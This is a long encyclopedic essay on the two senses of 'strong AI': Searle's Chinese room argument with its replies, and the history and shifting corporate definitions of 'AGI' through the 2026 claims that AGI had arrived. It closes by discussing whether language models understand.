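# Strong AI and the goal of machines that reason, plan and understand language with common sense

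## How "strong AI" came to have two meanings

The term "strong AI" has two meanings in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The American philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands and has other mental states. Since around 2000, many writers have used it for the goal of building a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It helps to call the claim "Searle's strong AI" and the goal "human-level AI", because a machine could satisfy one and fail the other.

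Suppose a program could do any office job, from keeping the accounts to negotiating a lease, as well as a competent employee, yet understood no more than a pocket calculator does. It would be human-level AI, at least for desk work, but Searle's strong AI would be false of it. The reverse is also possible in principle. A program that understood short stories about restaurants, but could do nothing else, would bear out Searle's strong AI while falling far short of human level. Searle was considering a case close to this second one.

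A narrow AI system, such as a chess program, can do one task or a small set of tasks. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable settings) that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has been the usual name for human-level AI since the 2000s, though people define it in quite different ways.

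### The goal before it had its own name

The founders of the field had no special term for human-level AI because that was roughly what they meant by AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 towards a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that people could describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They forecast a "significant advance" on one or more of these problems during the study. Later readers have made fun of the timetable, which was optimistic but did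 not promise complete solutions.

McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the computers of the day might well be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They also suggested that much human thinking may consist of handling words by rules, some for reasoning and some for guessing. If that were right, studying language and studying reasoning would be more or less the same work, and there would be little reason to expect a machine to have one ability without the other.

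The *Oxford English Dictionary* gives their proposal as the first use of "artificial intelligence" in the modern sense. Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, observed that the four used the phrase without quotation marks or any other sign that they were coining it, so it may already have been current in conversation, or they may have thought its meaning obvious. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some participants at the 1956 workshop lobbied instead for "complex information processing", a more modest name.

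The forecasts that followed covered the whole range of human ability. Herbert Simon, who had worked with Allen Newell on some of the first reasoning programs, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Minsky said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. According to Scientific American, Minsky expected in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

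Simon's twenty years ran out in 1985 with no such machine in sight. His standard was the ability to do any work, and he didn't mention minds or understanding. Minsky's list is broader and includes a physical task, greasing a car. Later definitions of human-level AI have kept Simon's standard of useful work far more often than they have included physical tasks.

Newell and Simon came nearer to a definition eleven years after that forecast. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), the printed version of their Turing Award lecture, they hypothesized that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". Such a system is a machine that stores symbols and builds, copies and changes structures made of them, as an ordinary digital computer does. They defined general intelligent action by behaviour, with the same scope of intelligence as seen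 in human action. In any real situation, the system must be able to behave in a way that suits its own ends and the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They were therefore using "general" in this role at least two decades before the term AGI appeared.

### Searle's claim about minds

Newell and Simon cared about more than behaviour, however. In 1963 they had written that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Searle (1980) quoted this further claim in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, praised its "straightforwardness", and then set out to refute it.

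Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a human reader would say no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program also answered no, because its programmers had given it a stored representation of what people know about restaurants. According to Searle, the program's supporters claimed that it literally understood the story and that it explained how humans understand stories.

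Searle distinguished strong AI, which he criticized, from weak or "cautious" AI, which he had no objection to. Weak AI was the view that a computer is mainly valuable to the study of the mind as "a very powerful tool" that lets researchers formulate and test hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI was the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", so that computers with the right programs "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states". On the strong view, the programs are themselves the explanations of human thought, rather than only a means of testing explanations.

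"Weak", in this scheme, describes how much a person claims for a computer, not how much the computer can do. Two researchers could agree about every answer a machine would ever give and still disagree over strong and weak AI. In his Chinese room argument, Searle imagined a man following rules for handling Chinese symbols he cannot read, and assumed that the answers would be indistinguishable from those of native speakers. He disputed whether understanding follows from this human-level performance.

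Schank's program also shows how much Searle's "strong AI" differed from the later term, which means the opposite of "narrow AI." The program could handle a restricted kind of story and very little else, which makes it narrow by any standard, but in 1980 it was Searle's leading example of the programs that advocates of strong AI were making claims about.

Searle may have added a little to the confusion. His article's abstract applies the label to "any attempt literally to create intentionality artificially", intentionality being the philosophers' word for the way thoughts are about things. Because this describes an attempt, someone who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that strong AI was something engineers were trying to build, and might then use the name for any very ambitious machine. The ordinary English sense of "strong" probably caused more of the confusion, since people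 who had never read Searle could take "strong AI" to mean powerful AI.

### Lean years, and a search for new names

While philosophers argued over Searle's claim, the engineering goal lost much of its standing. By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had badly underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies pressed for useful "applied" systems. Funding returned in the early 1980s. Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation Computer project aimed, among other things, to build machines that could hold a casual conversation, and companies elsewhere bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. By the end of the decade confidence had collapsed again, and the Japanese project never met its goals.

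Researchers in the 1990s turned to problems where they could check the results and find customers, such as speech recognition and, later, recommending products. This work went well, but it also made the original ambition embarrassing to mention. John Markoff wrote in the *New York Times* in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided even the term artificial intelligence for fear of being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers". Ben Goertzel, a researcher who kept talking about human-level machines, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who spoke of building thinking machines in those years came across as a "nutcase".

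Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, symbolized the period. Its success was awkward for researchers who wanted broad, humanlike machines, because it was better than any person at a game long associated with intelligence but could not play draughts. People who still cared about the older goal needed a term to distinguish that goal from work like Deep Blue, and several were available.

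The best-known writer to use "strong AI" in a different sense from Searle's was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses the term for machine intelligence with the full human range, and he had been using it in much the same way for some years. He contrasted it with "narrow AI", which classifies machines by the breadth of what they can do. Searle's terms had classified opinions about whether a program could have a mind. Someone could therefore hold the strong AI view, in Searle's sense, about Schank's restaurant program, even though Kurzweil's definition makes the program narrow AI. Many later glossaries added to the confusion by treating "weak AI" and "narrow AI" as synonyms. "Strong AI is impossible" can now mean that no program could have a mind or that no machine could match the full range of human intelligence, and the first claim is compatible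 with a machine that takes over every office job in the world.

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and almost nobody noticed. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud was worried about automated arms production and warfare, and wanted a term for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud wrote that such systems need not be conscious or have any other capacity that their use did not strictly require. Whether the software understood anything did not matter for the paper's purposes, since a general in charge of a fully automated army would have no practical reason to care.

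The coinage of "artificial general intelligence" that caught on was separate from Gubrud's. Goertzel described it in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a collection of papers they were editing on approaches to powerful AI, with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this was too controversial, presumably because it implied that everyone else's AI was not real, and e-mailed some friends for better ideas. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Pei Wang, another researcher in the group, would have preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows the Chinese word order. Goertzel did not love Legg's phrase but came to think it was better than the alternatives, and learned of Gubrud's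 paper only a few years later.

Accounts differ on the dates. Goertzel put Legg's suggestion in "2002 or so", which leaves 2001 open, and said the book came out in 2005. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says Goertzel popularized the term in 2007, which is also the copyright year of the Springer volume. 2007 is the better date for publication because the book itself is stronger evidence than Goertzel's memory, written down about four years after the fact. The date of the e-mail rests on little besides his recollection, so it can only be given as "about 2002".

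Goertzel gave two reasons for not adopting Kurzweil's term "strong AI". First, the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and calling existing systems weak seemed "needlessly insulting" to the people who had built them. Deep Blue, for example, was a rather strong chess player. Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow", but the two editors thought the two words were a poor match. Second, "strong AI" already had a specific meaning in philosophy, the one Searle gave it.

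Goertzel's blog post summarises Searle's meaning slightly inaccurately. It describes strong AI as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Searle's claim was that running the right program is enough for a mind. Someone could accept the inference from behaviour to mind as a rule of thumb and still think the program had nothing to do with why the system has a mind. Goertzel blurred Searle's sense even while deliberately avoiding it, so it is not surprising that people with no interest in the matter did too.

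"AGI" was attractive because it kept the familiar letters AI and echoed the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel acknowledged problems with all three words. No real system is totally general, since each will be better at some problems than at others. Hardly anyone has a clear idea of what intelligence is, and Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected more than seventy definitions. "Artificial" seemed wrong to Goertzel for something that might be more than a tool.

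### What the new name did for its users

For Goertzel's circle, the name identified a community. The book and a series of conferences followed, and researchers could now find colleagues by saying they worked on AGI. Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American, described the term as an effort "to get back to that original goal" after colleagues had concentrated on single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative". Bryson says it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else, whose aims it dismissed as narrow and therefore frivolous.

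Both descriptions can be true, but Bryson has the stronger argument on the substance. For decades, predicting the next word was a modest component of speech recognizers and about as narrow a problem as the field had. Language models grew out of that problem, and people now claim that these models are general. Anyone sorting projects into general and narrow in 2002 would have wrongly classified next-word prediction as narrow.

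The name "AGI" also let people set aside the question of consciousness. Gubrud had done so explicitly, and Goertzel and Pennachin did so by leaving "strong AI" to the philosophers. This helped researchers, who could propose a test for AGI or forecast its arrival without first having a theory of what understanding is, and could expect opponents who agreed with Searle to join the discussion. But the term was vaguer than Searle's claim, which is fairly definite, whatever its faults. People could interpret "general" and "intelligence" more or less as they liked, and they did so as the stakes rose.

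Mitchell described one such change. When it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle physical objects, people quietly dropped physical tasks, such as Minsky's example of greasing a car, from common definitions of AGI. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This is defensible, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to grease a car. Still, people narrowed the definition after physical tasks had proved hard, and the remaining goal is easier than Simon's or Minsky's.

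### Charters and contracts

Companies then took up the term. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Simon's 1965 standard, this definition leaves out minds, but it replaces "any work" with most of the work that people pay for. It doesn't specify which humans, how much autonomy, or whether "most" is measured by occupations, hours or wages. A system that could do the great majority of desk jobs but no physical work such as plumbing might or might not qualify, depending on how these terms are defined.

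OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave the company's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. This differs from requiring them to be "highly autonomous", since an adviser could be smarter than any human yet never act on its own. Sam Altman, the chief executive, loosened the definition further in a 2024 interview, as Scientific American reported, by saying that AGI no longer seemed like a moment in time and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

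The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI vary widely, in ways that mainly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it or the mystique of a fringe ideology. This is too hasty as a general theory of why people use the term. It does not fit Gubrud, who was trying to prevent an arms race, and it hardly fits Goertzel, for whom the subject was a professional liability when the book was being prepared. But OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is strong evidence for Hanna and Bender's view of how companies use the term.

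Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and in return it received rights to use OpenAI's technology. The licence originally covered only systems short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft's rights therefore depended on a term that researchers had never managed to define. OpenAI had a financial motive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a motive to resist. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This does not measure intelligence, since a very good narrow system might meet the target and a machine with every human ability might miss it because too few customers bought it.

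OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their deal in October 2025. *The Man Who Invented AGI*, Briefly's digest of a WIRED article, reports that the new deal still hinged on what would happen if OpenAI achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration that it had. By September 2026 the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoting The New Stack). An OpenAI executive could now say that AGI had arrived without setting off a dispute with Microsoft.

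### The declarations of September 2026

Brockman spoke on 3 September 2026 at a press briefing for the release of OpenAI's new language model, GPT-6 Astra. The remarks were more tentative than the headlines. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman, asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, answered, "I think it might be about this model." Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", gave "I think we're there" as a personal opinion, and left others to decide whether the model qualified. The briefing ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler took the briefing as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term, and saw no downside for OpenAI in using it as one.

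Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Nvidia makes the chips on which companies train most large models, and Huang's post noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more on the way. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. He based the first, in March, on the popularity of OpenClaw, a software agent. Between the two, on an August earnings call, he dismissed the milestone as senseless and added that AGI was already here for certain tasks, though AGI limited to certain tasks is hard to tell apart from narrow AI.

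Both men may be right despite their commercial interests, but nobody can check. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field that Goertzel helped to name, responded within a week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test. Brockman could at least have used the definition in OpenAI's charter and argued that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which economists could then have disputed. After trying the model, Goertzel told Musser that it did nothing Goertzel could not do unaided, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

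There is also a serious case that the announcement came late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Their argument depends on separating how many kinds of task a system can attempt from how well it does them, two properties that the word AGI now conflates. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything a user asked. On that view, "general" describes the range of tasks and not the level of performance. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word of arbitrary text demands a great deal of knowledge about the world,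 and a system that masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities along the way.

Human beings are a poor guide here. People with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics or play chess, so in humans language is one faculty among several. Agüera y Arcas accepts this but replies that language models have no such clean division. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, raises a different objection. He holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet and would learn better than people do from far less. Whether this counts against the 2023 date depends on whether "general" describes what a system can do or how it learned to do it, and the people who chose the word in 2002 did not settle that.

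If breadth alone is the standard, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have much the better claim, and nothing special happened in September 2026. But that standard leaves out most of what made the goal worth naming. A system that attempts everything and does much of it badly is general, but it is not human-level AI, nor is it what Simon forecast or what OpenAI's charter describes. Few people now use "AGI" in the sense they recommend. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many who say AGI mean something far beyond human ability, and that others are asking "does it have a soul or is it conscious?", a question that Gubrud had expressly ruled out and Goertzel had left to Searle.

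## Searle's argument that a program cannot understand

The Yale program that answered questions about the burnt hamburger was called SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. A script is a stored description of what usually happens in a familiar situation. In a restaurant, people come in, order, get their food, eat, pay, tip and leave. Stories leave out most of these steps, and SAM used its script to fill them in. Searle paired the burnt hamburger with a second story, in which the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip before paying. Searle doesn't state in either story whether the man ate. Readers assume that he ate the second hamburger but not the first, and the program could give the same answers.

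Searle disputed both the claim that the program understood the story and the claim that it explained human understanding. Someone could accept the first claim without accepting the second, since a machine might understand by a method that no human brain uses.

In a note, Searle said that he was not committing Schank to either claim. Schank had written in 1978 that SAM understands stories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. SAM did understand by that definition, but Searle was using the word in its ordinary sense, in which someone who understands the story knows what a hamburger is. He also meant his argument to cover any possible program, however different from SAM.

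### Inside the Chinese room

Searle proposed testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if the theory were true of his own mind. He therefore imagined doing SAM's job by hand, in a language he could not read.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and could not tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first purely by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules a program. In time he gets so good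 at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and his answers are as good as his Chinese ones. Yet he understands all of the English and none of the Chinese, so understanding must take more than giving good answers. He does everything with the Chinese symbols that a computer would do, so Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand them either. He described its understanding as "zero", unlike his own partial understanding of German.

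The rule book must include general methods, such as a procedure for addition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite list of questions and answers covers them all. The man's work is therefore far more elaborate than looking up answers in a long list, as people often picture it. This does not affect Searle's argument, because he allowed the room to use any program.

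The Chinese room is mainly an argument against the first claim. Searle was more cautious about the second, that the program explains human understanding. If he can run the program without understanding, running it is not enough for understanding, but it might still be part of how people understand. He called this an empirical possibility and admitted he had not shown it to be false, but said nobody had given any reason to believe it.

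### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Searle later restated his case more formally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the version of 1990, which in slightly plainer words runs:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents. Their states mean something.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as meaning nor enough to produce it.
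4. Therefore, a program is neither the same thing as a mind nor enough to produce one.

The kind of meaning at issue is intentionality, or aboutness. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, whereas a vague anxiety may not be about anything. Searle distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of thoughts from the derived intentionality of words on a page, which are about something only because people interpret them that way. Some early critics objected that the symbols in the room are Chinese and therefore have meaning. Searle replied that their meaning is derived from the Chinese speakers outside, and that neither the man nor a computer in his place has any of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the distinction and holds that all intentionality is derived, including our own. He treats saying that someone believes something as a way of predicting what that person will do. If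 this works equally well for a machine, then in his view the machine has beliefs in the only sense there is.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. Taken on its own, it is open to a parody by the philosopher David Chalmers. Recipes are formal too, and form is not enough to make anything crumbly, but it doesn't follow that a cook who carries out a recipe can't produce a crumbly cake. Similarly, a running program is a physical process with effects that a program sitting on a shelf doesn't have. Searle could answer that the man in the room does run the program, and there is still no understanding. That is a fair answer, but then the formal version adds little to the thought experiment, and the case still depends on whether the man's ignorance shows that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

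### The systems reply

Searle tried the argument out on AI researchers before publishing it, and he answers their objections in his article. The most common was the systems reply. Its defenders say the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, much as a processor is one part of a computer. They argue that the system as a whole understands Chinese even though the man does not.

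Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still would not know which Chinese word means hamburger. If he doesn't understand Chinese, Searle argued, the system can't either, "because the system is just a part of him". He added that he felt embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found it so implausible that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man alone could not.

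The first half of this is a poor argument, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing, gives the example of a fielder catching a cricket ball. Parts of the fielder's brain may solve equations that he couldn't solve on paper. So the system could be part of the man and understand Chinese even though he doesn't. John Haugeland, another philosopher, argued along related lines that the man who memorizes the rules consciously carries out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind, and that there is no reason why he should share that mind's understanding.

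David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, developed this into what is now usually called the virtual mind reply. Marvin Minsky gave an early form of it in 1980. Searle's example uses only third-person questions about restaurants, but a program that could pass for a native speaker would also have to answer "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" Its answers would not describe Searle's height, breakfast or politics. Suppose the same program also answered in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and denied knowing any Chinese. If anyone understands these conversations, it is not Searle, so his failure to understand them is not evidence that nobody does.

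Cole's examples show that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place, but they don't show that the system understands anything. A character in a novel also has a height and opinions that differ from the author's, yet understands nothing. Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question by simply insisting that the system understands, and he was right about its bolder defenders. From here on, both sides rely on intuition. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that some disembodied understanding accompanies their work. Others find it just as implausible that a system could discuss Mao sensibly for hours without understanding a word. Searle claimed to prove that a program could never be enough for understanding, so this stand-off leaves his claim unproven.

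Searle had a second answer, which does not depend on the man in the room. A stomach can be described as a device that takes in information and processes it, so if running a program were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too. In the 1990s he went further and argued that a physical process counts as computation only because an observer interprets it that way. He said that somewhere in the molecules of a wall there is a pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers and the philosopher Ned Block replied that a computer running WordStar would also have responded correctly if someone had pressed a different key, while the wall would not, and that this fact about the computer does not depend on an observer. Neither side appeals to intuition here, and the reply defeats the wall example, at least in its crude form.

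### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what a hamburger is. Most people know because they have seen, cooked or eaten one. Supporters argue that if the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols could be connected to actual hamburgers and it might come to understand them.

Searle first pointed out that the robot reply gives up the original claim, because if understanding needs causal connections with the outside world, running the right program isn't enough. This argument is sound, and many critics have accepted it. He then adapted the thought experiment so that some of the Chinese symbols come from the robot's camera, and some of the symbols the man hands back move its legs. The man doesn't know this, and just has more symbols to match. Searle concluded that the robot has no mental states either.

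Jerry Fodor, one of the founders of the computational theory of mind, thought that this second step was a mistake. He agreed that a program alone is not enough, but held that a machine could have beliefs about the world if it were connected to the world in the right way. Putting a man in the robot's head to shuffle symbols is presumably the wrong way, but that does not show that every way is wrong. Several theories of meaning developed around that time describe what the right way might be. Roughly, according to one kind of theory, a state of a system represents kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes that state in a suitable manner. The system could be a brain or a computer, and it need not be aware of what it is doing.

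Searle never accepted these theories, because he thought of meaning as something in the conscious mind. The disagreement over the robot is therefore about meaning. If the right connections are enough for a symbol to be about hamburgers, the man's ignorance doesn't matter, but adding a camera makes no difference if meaning has to be present to someone's mind. The thought experiment can't settle the question, since it convinces only people who already agree with Searle about meaning. But defenders of strong AI as Searle defined it have to change their position to use the robot reply. They can no longer claim that the right program is enough, only that it is enough when suitably connected.

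### The brain simulator reply

The next reply changes only the machine's program, replacing the scripts with a simulation of every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is reading the story and answering the questions. According to this reply, anyone who denies that the machine understands must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

Searle first remarked that this objection was odd coming from AI researchers, since he had thought the whole idea of their project was that one can study the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagined the man operating a huge arrangement of water pipes and valves instead of handling symbols, with one connection for each synapse. When the man has turned on all the right taps, the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, nor do the two together.

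The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's evidence has changed. In the original room, he could report from the inside that he did not understand. Nobody can report from inside the pipes, so the argument now rests on the feeling that plumbing can't understand things. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued in 1990 that such feelings are worthless. They imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Similarly, the man with the taps may produce understanding too slowly for anyone to recognize. The comparison is a good warning about intuition, but it doesn't show that the pipes understand. Physicists have a theory of when electromagnetic waves are visible, but nobody has a comparable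 theory of when a physical process amounts to understanding.

A better response, which goes back to Zenon Pylyshyn's comment on the original article, is a thought experiment in which a brain is replaced gradually. Suppose a disease destroys one of Otto's neurons and surgeons install an artificial one, which Searle controls by radio from his room by following a program. It fires exactly when the old one would have. More neurons fail, and the surgeons replace each in the same way. Otto goes on talking as before, because every remaining neuron receives the same signals it always did. On Searle's view, Otto must at some stage stop meaning anything by what he says, though neither his friends nor, apparently, Otto himself could report the change. Searle could accept this strange consequence without contradiction, but he needs to explain what Otto loses and when.

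The Churchlands agreed with Searle about programs like SAM but thought the problem was the kind of computation they use. Brains use vast numbers of simple units working in parallel, and the man in the room is at best one of those units, so he shouldn't be expected to understand. Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a small set of rules, and said it was obvious that they would not understand Chinese, individually or collectively. The Churchlands replied that Patricia Churchland understands English even though no neuron in her brain does.

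Searle conceded that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved indistinguishably from a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He said we would change our minds once we learned that a program produced the behaviour, and the two sides disagree about whether we should.

### The other minds reply

One objection to Searle's argument is that we know other people understand things only from how they behave, so if a computer behaves the same way, it seems arbitrary to credit the people with understanding and not the computer. Searle replied briefly that he was asking what we mean when we say that people understand, not how we know that they do. He took the Chinese room to show that understanding can't just be a computation producing certain outputs.

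Searle is right that evidence for something is not the thing itself, since a perfect forgery can pass every available test. But he then has to say what the machine lacks, and it must be something we are entitled to ascribe to our neighbours but not to the machine. In later work he tied it to consciousness, arguing that a state is about something, in the full sense, only if it could be conscious. This makes his position clearer but harder to defend, because people readily say that toddlers and dogs understand a few words even when they have no view about what toddlers and dogs experience. It is also hard to see why understanding evolved if, as Searle maintained, a system without it could behave in every respect like one with it. Natural selection can act only on what animals do, so real understanding would have given our ancestors no advantage.

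Searle could say that brains produce the behaviour by understanding, even if other devices might produce it differently, just as birds fly by flapping their wings and aeroplanes fly without flapping. I find no decisive objection to that answer in the debate, but if it is right, understanding cannot be detected from the behaviour it produces.

### What the argument leaves open

Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so his conclusion does not limit what a computer can do, and a computer's success at any task does not count against it. An engineer who wants a machine to run a hospital can accept the whole argument and carry on working. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment as useless because he considered a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker close to science fiction. Later progress has undermined that objection without showing that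 Searle was wrong.

Searle believed that machines can think, because "we are precisely such machines". He accepted that Martians with brains made of different stuff might have minds, and that people might one day build an artificial brain that had one. He thought this was a matter for experiment, like whether photosynthesis could work with something other than chlorophyll. The artificial brain would need causal powers equal to those of a real one, but he did not know which powers matter. Critics have often complained about this gap, with some justice, since without an answer nobody can say what a builder should copy.

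### Applying the argument to language models

If Searle's argument succeeds against SAM, it also succeeds against language models, even though they work very differently from SAM. A language model can discuss hamburgers at length without anyone having written it a script about restaurants. But it runs on ordinary digital computers, which do arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and in principle a man with enough paper and time could do the same arithmetic by hand. He would produce fluent Chinese without understanding any of it.

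Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that the way language models achieve their fluency fatally undermines Searle's argument. But Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, so a new method doesn't undermine it merely by being new. Undermining it would require some reason to think that a process defined by form can produce meaning. After Searle died in late September 2025, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) reassessed him more favourably, arguing that intentionality and the Chinese room reveal real differences between what AI computes and what people think.

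Some of the recent disagreement is about whether a language model's words have meaning, rather than whether the model has a mind. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have meaning only if the right kinds of intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. It rejects the suggestion that a model borrows its meanings by deferring to human speakers, but accepts that readers can still acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what the model produces. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite extreme. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted and discussed in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs and desires. Searle's position allows something in between, because a chatbot's sentence about train times could have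 derived intentionality, like a printed timetable, without anything in the chatbot knowing about trains.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend machine minds more moderately in *Deflating Deflationism*. They revive the other minds reply as a default rule that if something converses coherently and knowledgeably, we should credit it with beliefs and knowledge unless there is special reason not to. They then examine two supposed reasons. One is that models fail at tasks that real understanding should let them manage, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". But a model typically receives that word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make revealing mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

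Searle does not need the first reason, because he assumed a machine that makes no mistakes. His argument is closer to the second, that we can explain a model's behaviour by how it came about, without mentioning beliefs. He similarly remarked that we would stop crediting the robot with a mind once we knew about its program. Grzankowski and colleagues object that such explanations tend to assume what they are meant to prove. A full account of the neurons in a human brain need not mention beliefs either, but nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs.

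They are much more cautious about consciousness, however, which narrows their disagreement with Searle. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and says language models lack the second kind. Someone could accept that a model understands in the functional sense and still think Searle was right about the sense he cared about. The remaining question is whether ordinary understanding requires experience, and in the Chinese room argument Searle mostly assumes that it does rather than showing it.

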